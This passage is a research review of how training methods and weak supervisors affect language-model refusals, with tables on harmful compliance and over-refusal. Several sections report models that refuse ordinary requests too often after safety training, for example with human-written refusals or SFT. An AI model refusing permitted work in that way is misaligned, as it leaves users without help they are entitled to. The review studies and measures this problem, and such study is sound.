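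The source of the response pairs matters as much as the loss. Razin and colleagues used response pairs to train a model to refuse, but it refused less afterwards. The same happened to Gemma-2B-IT, whose refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, because the starting models already refused most of them. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite failure in a small language model. The model's developers used human-written refusals, which the model was unlikely to write itself, as the preferred responses. The model then refused too much and lost other skills. Refusals that the model had written itself under a special instruction caused neither problem.

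### Five methods on one model

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper, compared more methods on one base model, LLaMA-7B. The team started from an SFT model trained on general instructions, then trained it further with each of four kinds of preference optimization on a mixture of general and safety data. Among these, PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here with a reward model. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. ORPO adds a pairwise term to the SFT loss and has no frozen reference model. The team also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, without further training.

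The table gives harmful compliance when the models wrote with little randomness. PKU-SafeRLHF is the source of the safety training data, and the other two test sets are new to the models.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| Best of 16 SFT responses | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
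| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The SFT model had seen no safety data, so the gap between it and the other models combines the effect of the method with the effect of the data, as Janiak and colleagues acknowledge. The gap is therefore not clear evidence against imitation. The comparison among the preference methods is fairer, but its result did not hold up on a second model, Qwen2, which generated responses with more randomness. There, KTO complied with 16.9% of the BeaverTails requests and 15.8% of the DataAdvisor ones, against 42.4% and 42.1% for DPO.

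Over-refusal was 2.2% or less for every method in the table. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because Janiak and colleagues measured over-refusal on ordinary instructions, which seldom look dangerous. False refusals rose steeply when they let PPO drift further from its starting model, so they set the drift penalty to prevent this.

The best-of-16 row illustrates the independence problem from the toy model. When sampled with more randomness, the SFT model gave safe responses to 8.7% of the DataAdvisor requests. If its 16 responses to each request had been independent, about 77% of the requests would have had at least one safe response. The reward model picked a safe response for only 26%. Either the SFT model responded to most requests in the same way every time, or the reward model failed to pick the safe responses.

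### Rewarding a safe answer instead of a refusal

Developers can also change what they reward. Under refusal training, the model decides whether to refuse based on what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, gives an example in which the company's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic mixture but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

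Their alternative, safe-completion training, gives each response a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and rewards the product h · s. With invented scores, for example, a dangerous full answer (s = 0) gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, a bare refusal (s = 1, h = 0.1) gets 0.1, and a general answer without the dangerous details (s = 1, h = 0.6) gets 0.6. Scoring responses this way is harder for a judge than choosing the less harmful one. If a weak judge overlooks a dangerous detail and gives a safety score of 1, the reward depends only on helpfulness, and the most detailed response may well get the highest reward.

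Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. One learned to refuse or comply, and the other learned safe completion. Both went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares two training targets rather than imitation with preference optimization. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, the two were equally safe, and safe completion scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

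Human reviewers judged a separate sample of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses safe, compared with 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of the pairs and less helpful in 30%. On malicious requests, safe-completion training raised the automatic helpfulness scores by more than a full point, but these scores are less persuasive because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score by definition, so a model that adds safety advice to its refusals must score higher.

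### Learning from a written policy

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a student to imitate a teacher on responses the student itself generates. The teacher is a copy of the student that is given a written safety policy before each request. The student generates a response without the policy, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. As with a judge in reinforcement learning, the feedback applies to the student's own response, but the teacher supplies a full set of probabilities at every token instead of one verdict at the end.

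The table compares this with two other ways of using the same policy: SFT on demonstrations from a strong model, and reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policy. The first figure in each cell is average harmful compliance on four test sets (StrongREJECT, AdvBench, WildJailbreak and Fortress). The second is over-refusal on XSTest, counting anything short of full compliance as a refusal.

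| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3%, 8.0% | 31.5%, 5.6% | 23.9%, 3.6% |
| SFT | 5.6%, 26.8% | 8.0%, 18.4% | 3.7%, 20.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.6%, 20.6% | 7.5%, 18.0% | 3.5%, 13.8% |
| PolicyAlign | 4.7%, 10.0% | 7.0%, 11.2% | 3.0%, 9.6% |

SFT and reinforcement learning reduced harmful compliance by almost the same amount, but reinforcement learning over-refused less on all three models, though by only 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B. It also preserved general ability better. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.8% on three knowledge and reasoning tests before training, 43.6% after reinforcement learning and 38.0% after SFT. In a separate test on financial questions, SFT raised over-refusal from almost nothing to 14.4%, while PolicyAlign kept it at 0.7%.

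PolicyAlign's advantage over SFT comes from its choice of training requests as well as its training signal. Wu and colleagues train on the requests where the policy changes the model's behaviour most. When they chose requests at random instead, Qwen2.5-7B gave in to 25.9% of the WildJailbreak attacks, compared with 13.7% after SFT. The SFT model was also trained to copy another model's text, which may explain some of its lost ability, as with the human-written refusals in *Index SLM Technical Report*.

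### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

An experiment that compares learning from a weak teacher with learning from a weak judge should start both students from the same model and train them on the same requests, including harmless ones that look dangerous. The cleanest version uses the same response pairs and the same weak-model judgments for both students. One student learns to imitate the preferred response in each pair, and the other learns from both responses through preference optimization. If the weak model writes the demonstrations instead, the students differ in the source of their training text as well as in the training method. Separating these two effects requires another group of students, trained by preference optimization on pairs of responses written by the weak model.

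The refusals also need to be as varied as the answers. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a control experiment that failed for this reason. Some models were trained on refusals and another on answers. The answers included 1,000 distinct texts, but the refusals included only 1 in one case and 154 in another. The refusal-trained models no longer responded selectively, which made their good safety scores uninformative. The researchers suggest generating a different refusal for every request.

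Which method looks better can also depend on when training stops. Zhao and colleagues tracked Gemma-2-2B over ten passes through the training data and found that most of the protection against prefilling arrived in the first pass, while over-refusal often fell with further training. DPO reduced general ability more than the SFT-based methods did as training went on. It is therefore safer to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal throughout training, and to compare over-refusal at points where the two students have the same rate of harmful compliance.

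## Does a student that imitates a weak teacher become better than the teacher?

The student usually becomes better than its teacher. The improvement is large on ordinary language tasks and much smaller on the tasks closest to refusal. In most of the experiments, the student imitates the teacher's labels rather than its text. The teacher marks an answer right or wrong, or picks the better of two responses, and the student learns to make the same judgment.

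### From language tasks to ChatGPT's preference data

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. In most experiments the weak labels were probabilities, which also showed how sure the weak model was.

On 22 classification tasks, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, students almost always outperformed their supervisors. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. The PGR also rose with the size of the student, which is encouraging because the long-term worry is about students far more capable than their supervisors. On chess puzzles, however, the PGR fell as students got larger. It could exceed 40% when the student and supervisor were close in size, but it was almost zero for large students with the smallest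 supervisors.

The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT responses human raters had preferred. It is the closest of the three to a harmlessness judgment and had the worst results. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback will scale poorly to superhuman models. They did not train a chatbot with the resulting reward models.

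Training the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate responses before using the weak labels, ignoring which responses the raters had preferred, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the PGR. Stopping the training on weak labels when accuracy on the correct labels peaked added about five more, and the two together brought the PGR to 30–40%. Only the extra text training is a usable method, since a developer who had the correct labels would not need a weak supervisor. Some of the gain from text training may have come from people or stronger models, because they could have written some of the responses.

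The PGR does not account for how well the student did before training. In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. A large model that already refuses sensibly could therefore get worse by copying a small teacher and still have a positive PGR.

### Copying the supervisor's errors

With unlimited data, the student would reproduce the weak labels perfectly, including their errors, and the PGR would be zero. The student can therefore improve on the teacher only if it fits the weak labels imperfectly.

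Burns and colleagues saw students begin to copy their supervisors' mistakes during training. On the ChatGPT data, when the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it could not have been memorizing repeated examples, as in ordinary overfitting. It must have been learning the general pattern of the weak model's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have added 15 points to the PGR.

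Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a weak model is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be copying a third of the wrong labels even if it agrees with every correct one.

Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suspect that pretrained models find it hard to fit the mistakes of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. To test whether the kind of mistake matters, they made artificial labels with the same accuracy but different errors. In one set-up, they trained linear classifiers on a single model's internal features and gave the weak classifier only some of the features. The student, which had all of them, could reproduce every mistake and barely improved on its supervisor. When they instead flipped the same number of labels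 at random, the student could not predict the errors and became much more accurate than its labels. In a separate test with fine-tuned models, they put all the errors on the longest prompts, and the students quickly learned the errors.

A weak model's errors about refusals, such as flagging every mention of chlorine, probably resemble the long-prompt errors more than the random ones.

Another experiment suggests that a student can copy its weak teacher's errors and still keep the distinctions it could make before. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the pretrained student's activations averaged 72% accuracy across several language tasks. After the student was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Weak training had therefore made the right answers easier to identify from the student's activations,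 although the student's own outputs were less than 78% accurate. Because the classifier needs correct labels, this method can show what the student represents but can't correct its errors when only weak labels are available.

### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' main remedy rewards the student for keeping to its own predictions when they conflict with the weak labels. Take a classifier that decides whether a request is unsafe. Let f be the student's probability of "unsafe", f_w the weak model's probability, and f̂ the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, depending on whether f exceeds a threshold. The loss is

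L_conf = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

where CE(f, q) = −q log f − (1 − q) log(1 − f) is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for two-way labels. This is the same as training the student towards a single target, (1 − α) f_w + α f̂. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels dominate early on.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process, and the weak model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.7. If the student gives 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the confidence loss sets the target at 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, so the student keeps its correct answer. But if the student starts at 0.6, its rounded prediction is 1 and the target becomes 0.925. The loss then pushes the student further towards the wrong answer than the weak label would have.

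On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied far fewer of their supervisors' errors. The loss did slightly worse than plain imitation when the student was small.

Using the confidence loss for refusals raises two problems. Burns and colleagues set its threshold so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. If only 5% of the requests in a batch were harmful, the same rule would push many harmless requests towards "unsafe". The proportion would have to come from the weak model's predictions instead, and related losses did badly on very unbalanced data. The balancing is also practical only when there are few possible labels. A student that copies a written refusal chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step, so the most successful version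 of imitation in the study does not carry over directly to demonstrations written by a weak model.

Later work on preference labels relies even more on what the student can already do. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, a half-billion-parameter model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one. One of the Claude agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched without labels for a direction in the strong model's activations that separated better responses from worse ones. It then gave little weight to training examples where this signal disagreed with the weak label. The method that failed to help Claude Sonnet 4 used the untrained model's own preferences between responses to correct the weak labels, but on the company's production data those preferences were too faint to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that a forced choice between "A" and "B" was too crude a way to ask for them.

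### How disagreement turns into improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a result that links the student's improvement to how badly it fits the teacher's labels. Write d(a, b) for the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Then

d(student, truth) ≤ d(teacher, truth) − d(student, teacher)

The last term is called the misfit. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least that amount.

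Suppose two wordings of one dangerous request each have a true harm score of 0.8. The teacher scores them 0.9 and 0.3 because the second wording is polite. The student represents both wordings as the same request, so it must give them the same score, and the closest it can get to the teacher's scores is their average, 0.6. The table shows this case, in which the student improves on the teacher, and two in which it does not.

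| Case | True scores | Teacher | Student | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher is inconsistent | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Teacher is consistently wrong | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Student cannot tell two different requests apart | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

A student that imitates a weak teacher discards the teacher's inconsistent errors because it cannot represent them, but it copies consistent errors, which it can represent perfectly. Consistent errors are the ones to worry about for refusals, since a weak model tends to be wrong in the same way each time in its blind spots.

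The last row breaks one of the theorem's assumptions, that the student can produce the true scores. The theorem also assumes that predictions are numbers, that the loss is squared error, and that the student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only the model's last linear layer. The student must also find the best fit to the teacher over the whole distribution of requests, which makes it the point in the set nearest to the teacher. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality.

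Charikar and colleagues also proved a version with extra error terms for a student that can only approximate the truth and learns from a finite sample. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, the gain was about as large as the misfit. The extra terms are not always small, however. On one molecular dataset, they trained a strong model with each of eight weak models as its supervisor, and all eight students exceeded the error limits given by the basic theorem. The best student's error was 1.07, against a limit of 0.90. Even so, choosing the student with the lowest predicted limit did pick the best one.

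When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one instead, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. A large misfit can therefore mean that the student has improved or got worse, and a developer without correct labels cannot easily tell which.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) argues that assuming the student can represent the true function does not explain why a larger student is usually necessary. It adds a residual term that can reduce the student's gain over the teacher. This term vanishes in an ideal case where the student's predictions match the average prediction of the teachers that could have led to that student.

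Deciding whether to refuse or answer is a classification problem, which the theorem does not cover. Yao, Yang and colleagues proved a weaker result for that setting in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). The student's error can be higher or lower than the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. So the student is not guaranteed to do better, and training reduces the disagreement that would allow it to improve on the teacher. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) similarly concludes that the student's performance approaches the teacher's unless training is constrained. Early stopping and the confidence loss are two such constraints.

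### Tests on harmlessness judgments

Yao and colleagues tested their theory on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of response pairs in which one response is marked as less harmful. They used three sets of 4,000 pairs: one to train models on correct labels, one for the weak model to label, and one for testing. The models came from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and the largest had between one and two billion parameters.

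Students did better when their teachers were larger. When Yao and colleagues trained the students longer, so that they imitated their teachers more closely, the students' accuracy fell towards the teachers'. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ended up below its teacher, GPT-2-Base, which scored 90.95%. Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters, scored 92.45% after training on correct labels. A model that small presumably knows very little about what is dangerous, so the preferred responses probably share a recognizable style, and we may learn little from the experiment about harder judgments.

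The one benefit of longer training was that it improved the students' calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The smallest models were the best calibrated, so students that imitated them more closely became less accurate but better calibrated. With larger teachers, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran a similar test with newer models and three harmlessness datasets. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. Each student learned to score responses in a way that reproduced the weak model's preferences. The table gives each student's gain in accuracy over the weak model from plain imitation, measured on the dataset it trained on.

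| Dataset | Llama student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | +3.09 points (PGR 123%) | +1.48 points (PGR 161%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | +4.91 points (PGR 146%) | +0.82 points (PGR about 1,000%) |
| RAIL | +1.03 points (PGR 56%) | −0.51 points (PGR −19%) |

The gains are modest, even though the PGRs are very high. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen ceiling model was less than a tenth of a point better than the weak model, so a gain of under one point produced a PGR of about 1,000%. Small gaps between weak and ceiling models are a large part of why the PGRs here differ so much from the 10% on ChatGPT's preference data. In the four cases with a PGR above 100%, the student beat the ceiling model, possibly because the human labels were noisy and the weak model's probabilities smoothed out some of the noise.

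The confidence loss did not repeat the success it had on language tasks. Compared with plain imitation, it helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three. On RAIL, it left both students worse than their supervisors.

Le and colleagues then tested each student on the two harmlessness datasets it had not trained on. They emphasize how fragile the gains are, but plain imitation held up fairly well for harmlessness. Students beat their weak supervisors in eleven of the twelve transfers, by up to 2.65 points, and tied in the other. They still scored well below a model trained on correct labels for the new dataset. That gap averaged 6.37 points across harmlessness and helpfulness data, and it was still 5.22 points when the student had trained on correct labels for its original dataset. Most of the gap therefore came from the change of dataset, which brought different raters, prompts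 and ideas of harm, and only about a point came from the weak supervision.

Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its activations move away from those of the pretrained model. In five of the six cases on the students' own datasets, it matched or beat plain imitation and scored at least 1.4 points above the supervisor. In the sixth, it brought the Qwen student back to its supervisor's level on RAIL. All of these results measure how well a model ranks existing responses. Le and colleagues left training a chatbot on the resulting scores for future work.

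### Unsafe prompts and toxic text

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) is a short study whose title comes closest to this subject, but its safety experiment measured classification rather than refusal. The smallest GPT-2 model supervised GPT-2-medium in identifying unsafe prompts, using a dataset of 6,421 unsafe and 5,047 safe prompts. Many of the safe prompts were plainly harmless, such as a question about the World Bank, so the test is a poor guide to over-refusal.

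The weak model scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, so the PGR was 0.025/0.138, or 0.181. Ye and colleagues then trained several weak models on different samples of the data and combined their votes. The student improved to 0.754, which they describe as a significant gain. But the weak labels improved more, to 0.731, so the student's lead over them shrank from 0.025 to 0.023 and the PGR fell to 0.174.

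For toxicity, they used GPT-1 and GPT-2 models and graded text that the models wrote. Each model continued a given sentence, and an automatic tool scored the continuation from 0 to 1. The average was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling. Ye and colleagues print a PGR of 0.373, but their own formula gives

(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.627

The printed figure is the share of the gap that the student did not recover (0.022/0.059). The corrected result is better than the printed one, and much better than the result on unsafe prompts.

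This result is still weak evidence about behaviour. Several of the printed continuations are gibberish, which can get a low toxicity score even if the model hasn't learned any restraint. Ye and colleagues also don't report the student's score before training, so the student may already have had some or all of its advantage over the teacher.

Ye and colleagues publish one example of an unsafe prompt, a question about how to build a website that plays adult videos automatically. The ceiling model apologizes and declines. The weak model writes a sentence about being grateful to its parents, and the student replies that it has no need to thank anyone. Ye and colleagues count this as a failure to recognize the unsafe prompt, which is fair, since neither the weak model nor the student refused. But the student's reply was also harmless, so it would fail only if the grader counted refusals rather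 than harmful compliance.

### Imitating what a weak model writes

A student that copies whole responses can still outperform the weak model that wrote them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) studies interactive tasks in which a model takes a series of actions, including simulated science experiments. Students trained on a weak model's action sequences consistently outperformed the weak model and recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. Organizing the sequences into a tree and searching it for the best combination of steps improved the results further. These tasks return a score for each attempt, which helps separate good sequences from bad ones, whereas refusals have no such score unless someone supplies a judge.

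*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) applies the idea to chat. It compares a weak model before and after alignment training, and generates training text by favouring the words that alignment made more likely. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters improved substantially after learning from 3-billion-parameter ones. The study measured improvement by how often graders preferred the models' answers in general conversation, so a model could score higher by answering a request it should have declined.

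Neither experiment measured refusals, and the newer work on harmlessness covers ranking or classifying existing text. The closest to a direct test is a baseline in *MACPO*'s comparison of training methods, in which a 70-billion-parameter student learned to imitate weak teachers' answers and its own answers were then graded for harmlessness.

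## Does a student trained on a weak judge's preferences become better than the judge?

When a weak model chooses between responses instead of writing them, its student can perform about as well as one trained on people's choices. Tao and Li got this result with a judge of only 125 million parameters. They did not measure how well the judge itself could answer requests, but it seems unlikely that it wrote as well as students 10 to 100 times its size. The result is less reassuring about refusals because the test data mix helpfulness with harmlessness, and later experiments found that such a judge does much worse on responses unlike the ones it learned from.

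### A judge with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li used HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 100,000 prompts, each with two responses and a crowd worker's verdict on which was more helpful and harmless. They split it in two and trained OPT-125M on one part, first to imitate the preferred responses and then by DPO. They hid the human verdicts on the other part and had the judge supply new ones, using the score

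r_w(x, y) = β log[π_w(y | x) / π_w^SFT(y | x)]

where π_w is the judge after DPO and π_w^SFT is the same model just before it. The response with the higher score wins. Dividing by the earlier probability should keep a response from winning just because its words are predictable. That matters for stock refusals.

The student first learned to imitate the response that the judge preferred in each pair, and then trained on the pairs with DPO. A second student of the same size trained the same way, using human labels for the same pairs. A large reward model scored both students' responses. The table includes two other small judges that Tao and Li tried.

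| Who chose between the responses | Score of the OPT-1.3B student | Score of the Mistral-7B student |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |

Before any of this training, OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2. Larger OPT students, up to 13 billion parameters, also matched or beat their counterparts trained on human labels, as did Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

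It is safer to say that students trained on the judge's labels matched those trained on human labels, at least for the smallest model. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 for the judge's labels and 4.67 for the human ones. Runs typically differed from their average by about 0.35, so the 0.14 gap is weak evidence of a difference. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of training on 100 prompts for each of five student models, and the students trained on the judge's labels won about half the time. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way.

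A larger judge barely helped the student. OPT-1.3B learned about equally well from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B. In some cases OPT-125M was a better judge than GPT-4, but GPT-4 had only a written prompt, whereas the small judges had specialised training on tens of thousands of verdicts from the same dataset.

### Why the human labels were easy to match

The judge agreed with the human verdicts on only 60.6% of the pairs, but its student could still do well because the human verdicts were also sometimes wrong, as measured by the scoring reward model. On the pairs where the judge and the humans disagreed, the reward model scored the judge's choice higher 44.3% of the time and the humans' choice higher 55.7% of the time. By that measure, the human labels were more accurate by only 11.4% of 39.4%, or about 4.5 percentage points over the whole dataset. Students trained on the two sets of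 labels should therefore perform about the same.

The judge's mistakes also did less harm than random ones. Tao and Li flipped 39.4% of the human labels at random, so that they agreed with people as often as the judge did. The student trained on these labels scored 3.91, compared with 4.84 for the judge's student. They then trained students only on pairs whose labels contradicted the human verdict. The student trained on the judge's errors still improved a lot, to 4.01, while the student trained on random flips fell to 1.53, worse than with no training. The judge tends to err where the two responses are nearly equal, so its errors do little harm, whereas random flips also reverse the obvious cases.

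This helps to explain the contrast with Burns and colleagues, whose students recovered only about a tenth of the gap when trained to predict human preferences. Burns and colleagues measured agreement with human labels, which Tao and Li consider a doubtful standard when the labels are this noisy.

The experiment provides limited evidence about refusals for two reasons. HH-RLHF mixes ordinary questions, where the better response is the more useful one, with requests that a model should decline. The judge also ranked only existing responses, so the experiment didn't test whether the judge could recognise a new kind of harmful or needlessly cautious response from the student.

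The experiment also can't separate the effects of imitation and preference optimization, because the student did both. Skipping the step where the student imitates the judge's chosen responses lowered the OPT-1.3B score from 4.84 to 3.83. Tao and Li give no score for imitation alone.

The only comparison of the student's writing with its judge's is indirect. For each prompt, Tao and Li measured how closely a model's response resembled the one people had preferred, then checked whether two models did well on the same prompts. The student's pattern was closer to that of a student trained on human labels (R² = 0.58) than to the judge's (R² = 0.49). This suggests the student was not simply copying the judge, but it doesn't show which wrote better. Better evidence is that, with the same judge, scores rose as the students grew from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, which would be odd if the judge's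 ability set the limit.

### Using only the verdicts the judge is sure of

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) follows the same method but uses the judge's confidence as well as its choice. It also reports separate results for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

They first changed the judge by replacing the small model's last layer with one that outputs a single score and training it as a reward model, instead of reading a preference off the probabilities of whole responses. On the harmlessness pairs, OPT-125M then agreed with people 69.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for Tao and Li's method. On the combined data, Tao and Li's method got 52.1%, but Tao and Li had reported 60.6%, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

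The judge agreed with people only 52.1% of the time, barely more often than a coin toss would, but surprisingly its labels worked about as well as human ones. Afzali and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which a large reward model scores the student's response above that of the same student after imitation only, so 50% means that preference optimization made no improvement. Averaged over four sizes of OPT student, the judge's labels gave 61.2% and human labels gave 59.9%. Either most of the judge's errors were on close calls, or this kind of test isn't very sensitive to the quality of the labels.

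Afzali and colleagues then kept only the pairs with the largest gaps between the judge's two scores. The results for the harmlessness data are below.

| Labels used | OPT-125M judging for OPT-1.3B | Qwen2.5-0.5B judging for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Judge, all pairs | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Judge, most confident 30% | 72.3% | 70.6% |

Discarding 70% of the data helped, but the best cut-off varied between datasets. Their final method therefore keeps every pair and multiplies its DPO loss by

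C = 2σ(s₁ − s₂) − 1

where s₁ and s₂ are the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. A lead of 3 points gives a weight of 0.91, a lead of 1 gives 0.46, and a lead of 0.1 gives 0.05. With human labels for only 30% of the harmlessness data, which went to train the judge, this method reached 72.9% and 72.0% for the two students. Ordinary DPO on human labels for all of the data reached 69.2% and 65.7%.

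These are single runs, and the results vary. For OPT-1.3B on the combined data, the human-label baseline is 64.4% in one comparison and 71.5% in another that looks like the same set-up. The higher figure would put the human labels ahead of the confidence-weighted judge, which got 69.9%. The advantage on harmlessness is larger and appears in both model families, so it is probably real, but I would not rely much on its exact size.

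One pair from Afzali and colleagues shows a limit that confidence weighting can't remove. A user asks how to hack into someone's bank account, and both responses give advice on defrauding people. The judge had almost no preference between them (C = 0.06), so the pair hardly affected the student. That is better than a confident choice, but the student couldn't have learned to refuse from this pair whichever response the judge preferred, because neither one refuses.

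### Judging the student's own responses

In all of these experiments, the judge ranked responses from a fixed dataset. The compounding gains in the toy model require the judge to keep choosing between new responses from the student, which is harder. Afzali and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student. At each step the student wrote two responses to a prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the student.

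The student hardly improved, reaching 55.1% with confidence weighting and 56.3% without it. With a public reward model as the judge, it reached 85.3%. That reward model also had about half a billion parameters, so size does not explain the weak judge's failure. Afzali and colleagues blame the weak judge's training data, because it had learned only from the dataset's pairs, and the student's new responses looked different from both the preferred and the rejected responses in those pairs.

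Training the same student on the fixed pairs worked better, but it is unclear by how much. The paper reports 61.3% for this student in this comparison but 73.3% elsewhere. The 61.3% may be a copying error, since the paper reports the same figure for OPT-13B.

### Preferences that do not carry over to other datasets

Changing the dataset can also expose a judge to unfamiliar responses, as in the transfer tests by Le and colleagues. The table shows how accurately their Llama student picked the less harmful response, with its judge's accuracy in brackets.

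| Trained on | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 73.1% (70.0%) | 92.7% (90.8%) | 88.5% (88.5%) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.2% (61.6%) | 90.8% (85.9%) | 79.2% (77.0%) |
| RAIL | 71.1% (68.6%) | 95.7% (93.6%) | 90.2% (89.2%) |

The student's score rose and fell with its judge's. The student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored very well on its own dataset but only 64.2% on Anthropic Harmless, nearly 9 points below the student trained on that dataset. Weak labels explain little of that gap, since training on PKU-SafeRLHF's correct labels gave only 64.9%. PKU-SafeRLHF is also so easy that students trained on either of the other datasets did better on it than the student trained on it.

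The failures are worse for helpfulness. A Llama student trained on weak labels from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between helpful responses, scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, not far above chance. Here the weak labels did lower the score on Anthropic's data, since training on HelpSteer3's correct labels gave 61.0%.

Le and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on one dataset pushes the strong model's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset, and away from the general ones it learned in pretraining. That is the reasoning behind ANCHOR, whose loss is

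L = L_weak + λD

L_weak is the usual loss for matching the judge's preferences, and D is the average squared difference between the student's activations on the response and those of a frozen copy of the original model. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.0001, the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. Stronger penalties did worse, so the student needs to change somewhat from the original model.

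Some evidence supports the explanation. The activations of ANCHOR students stayed closer to the original model's, and a linear classifier trained on them with correct HelpSteer3 labels predicted preferences better on all three helpfulness datasets. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 stayed below its judge on Anthropic's helpfulness data at every penalty strength tried. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the cause because their datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules at once.

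Students may learn to judge responses by length, among other cues. The preferred response is usually the shorter one in all three harmlessness datasets and the longer one in all three helpfulness datasets. A student that had learned "shorter is safer" would keep some of its accuracy on the other harmlessness datasets, but would also tend to favour bare refusals.

### Scoring each response against rules

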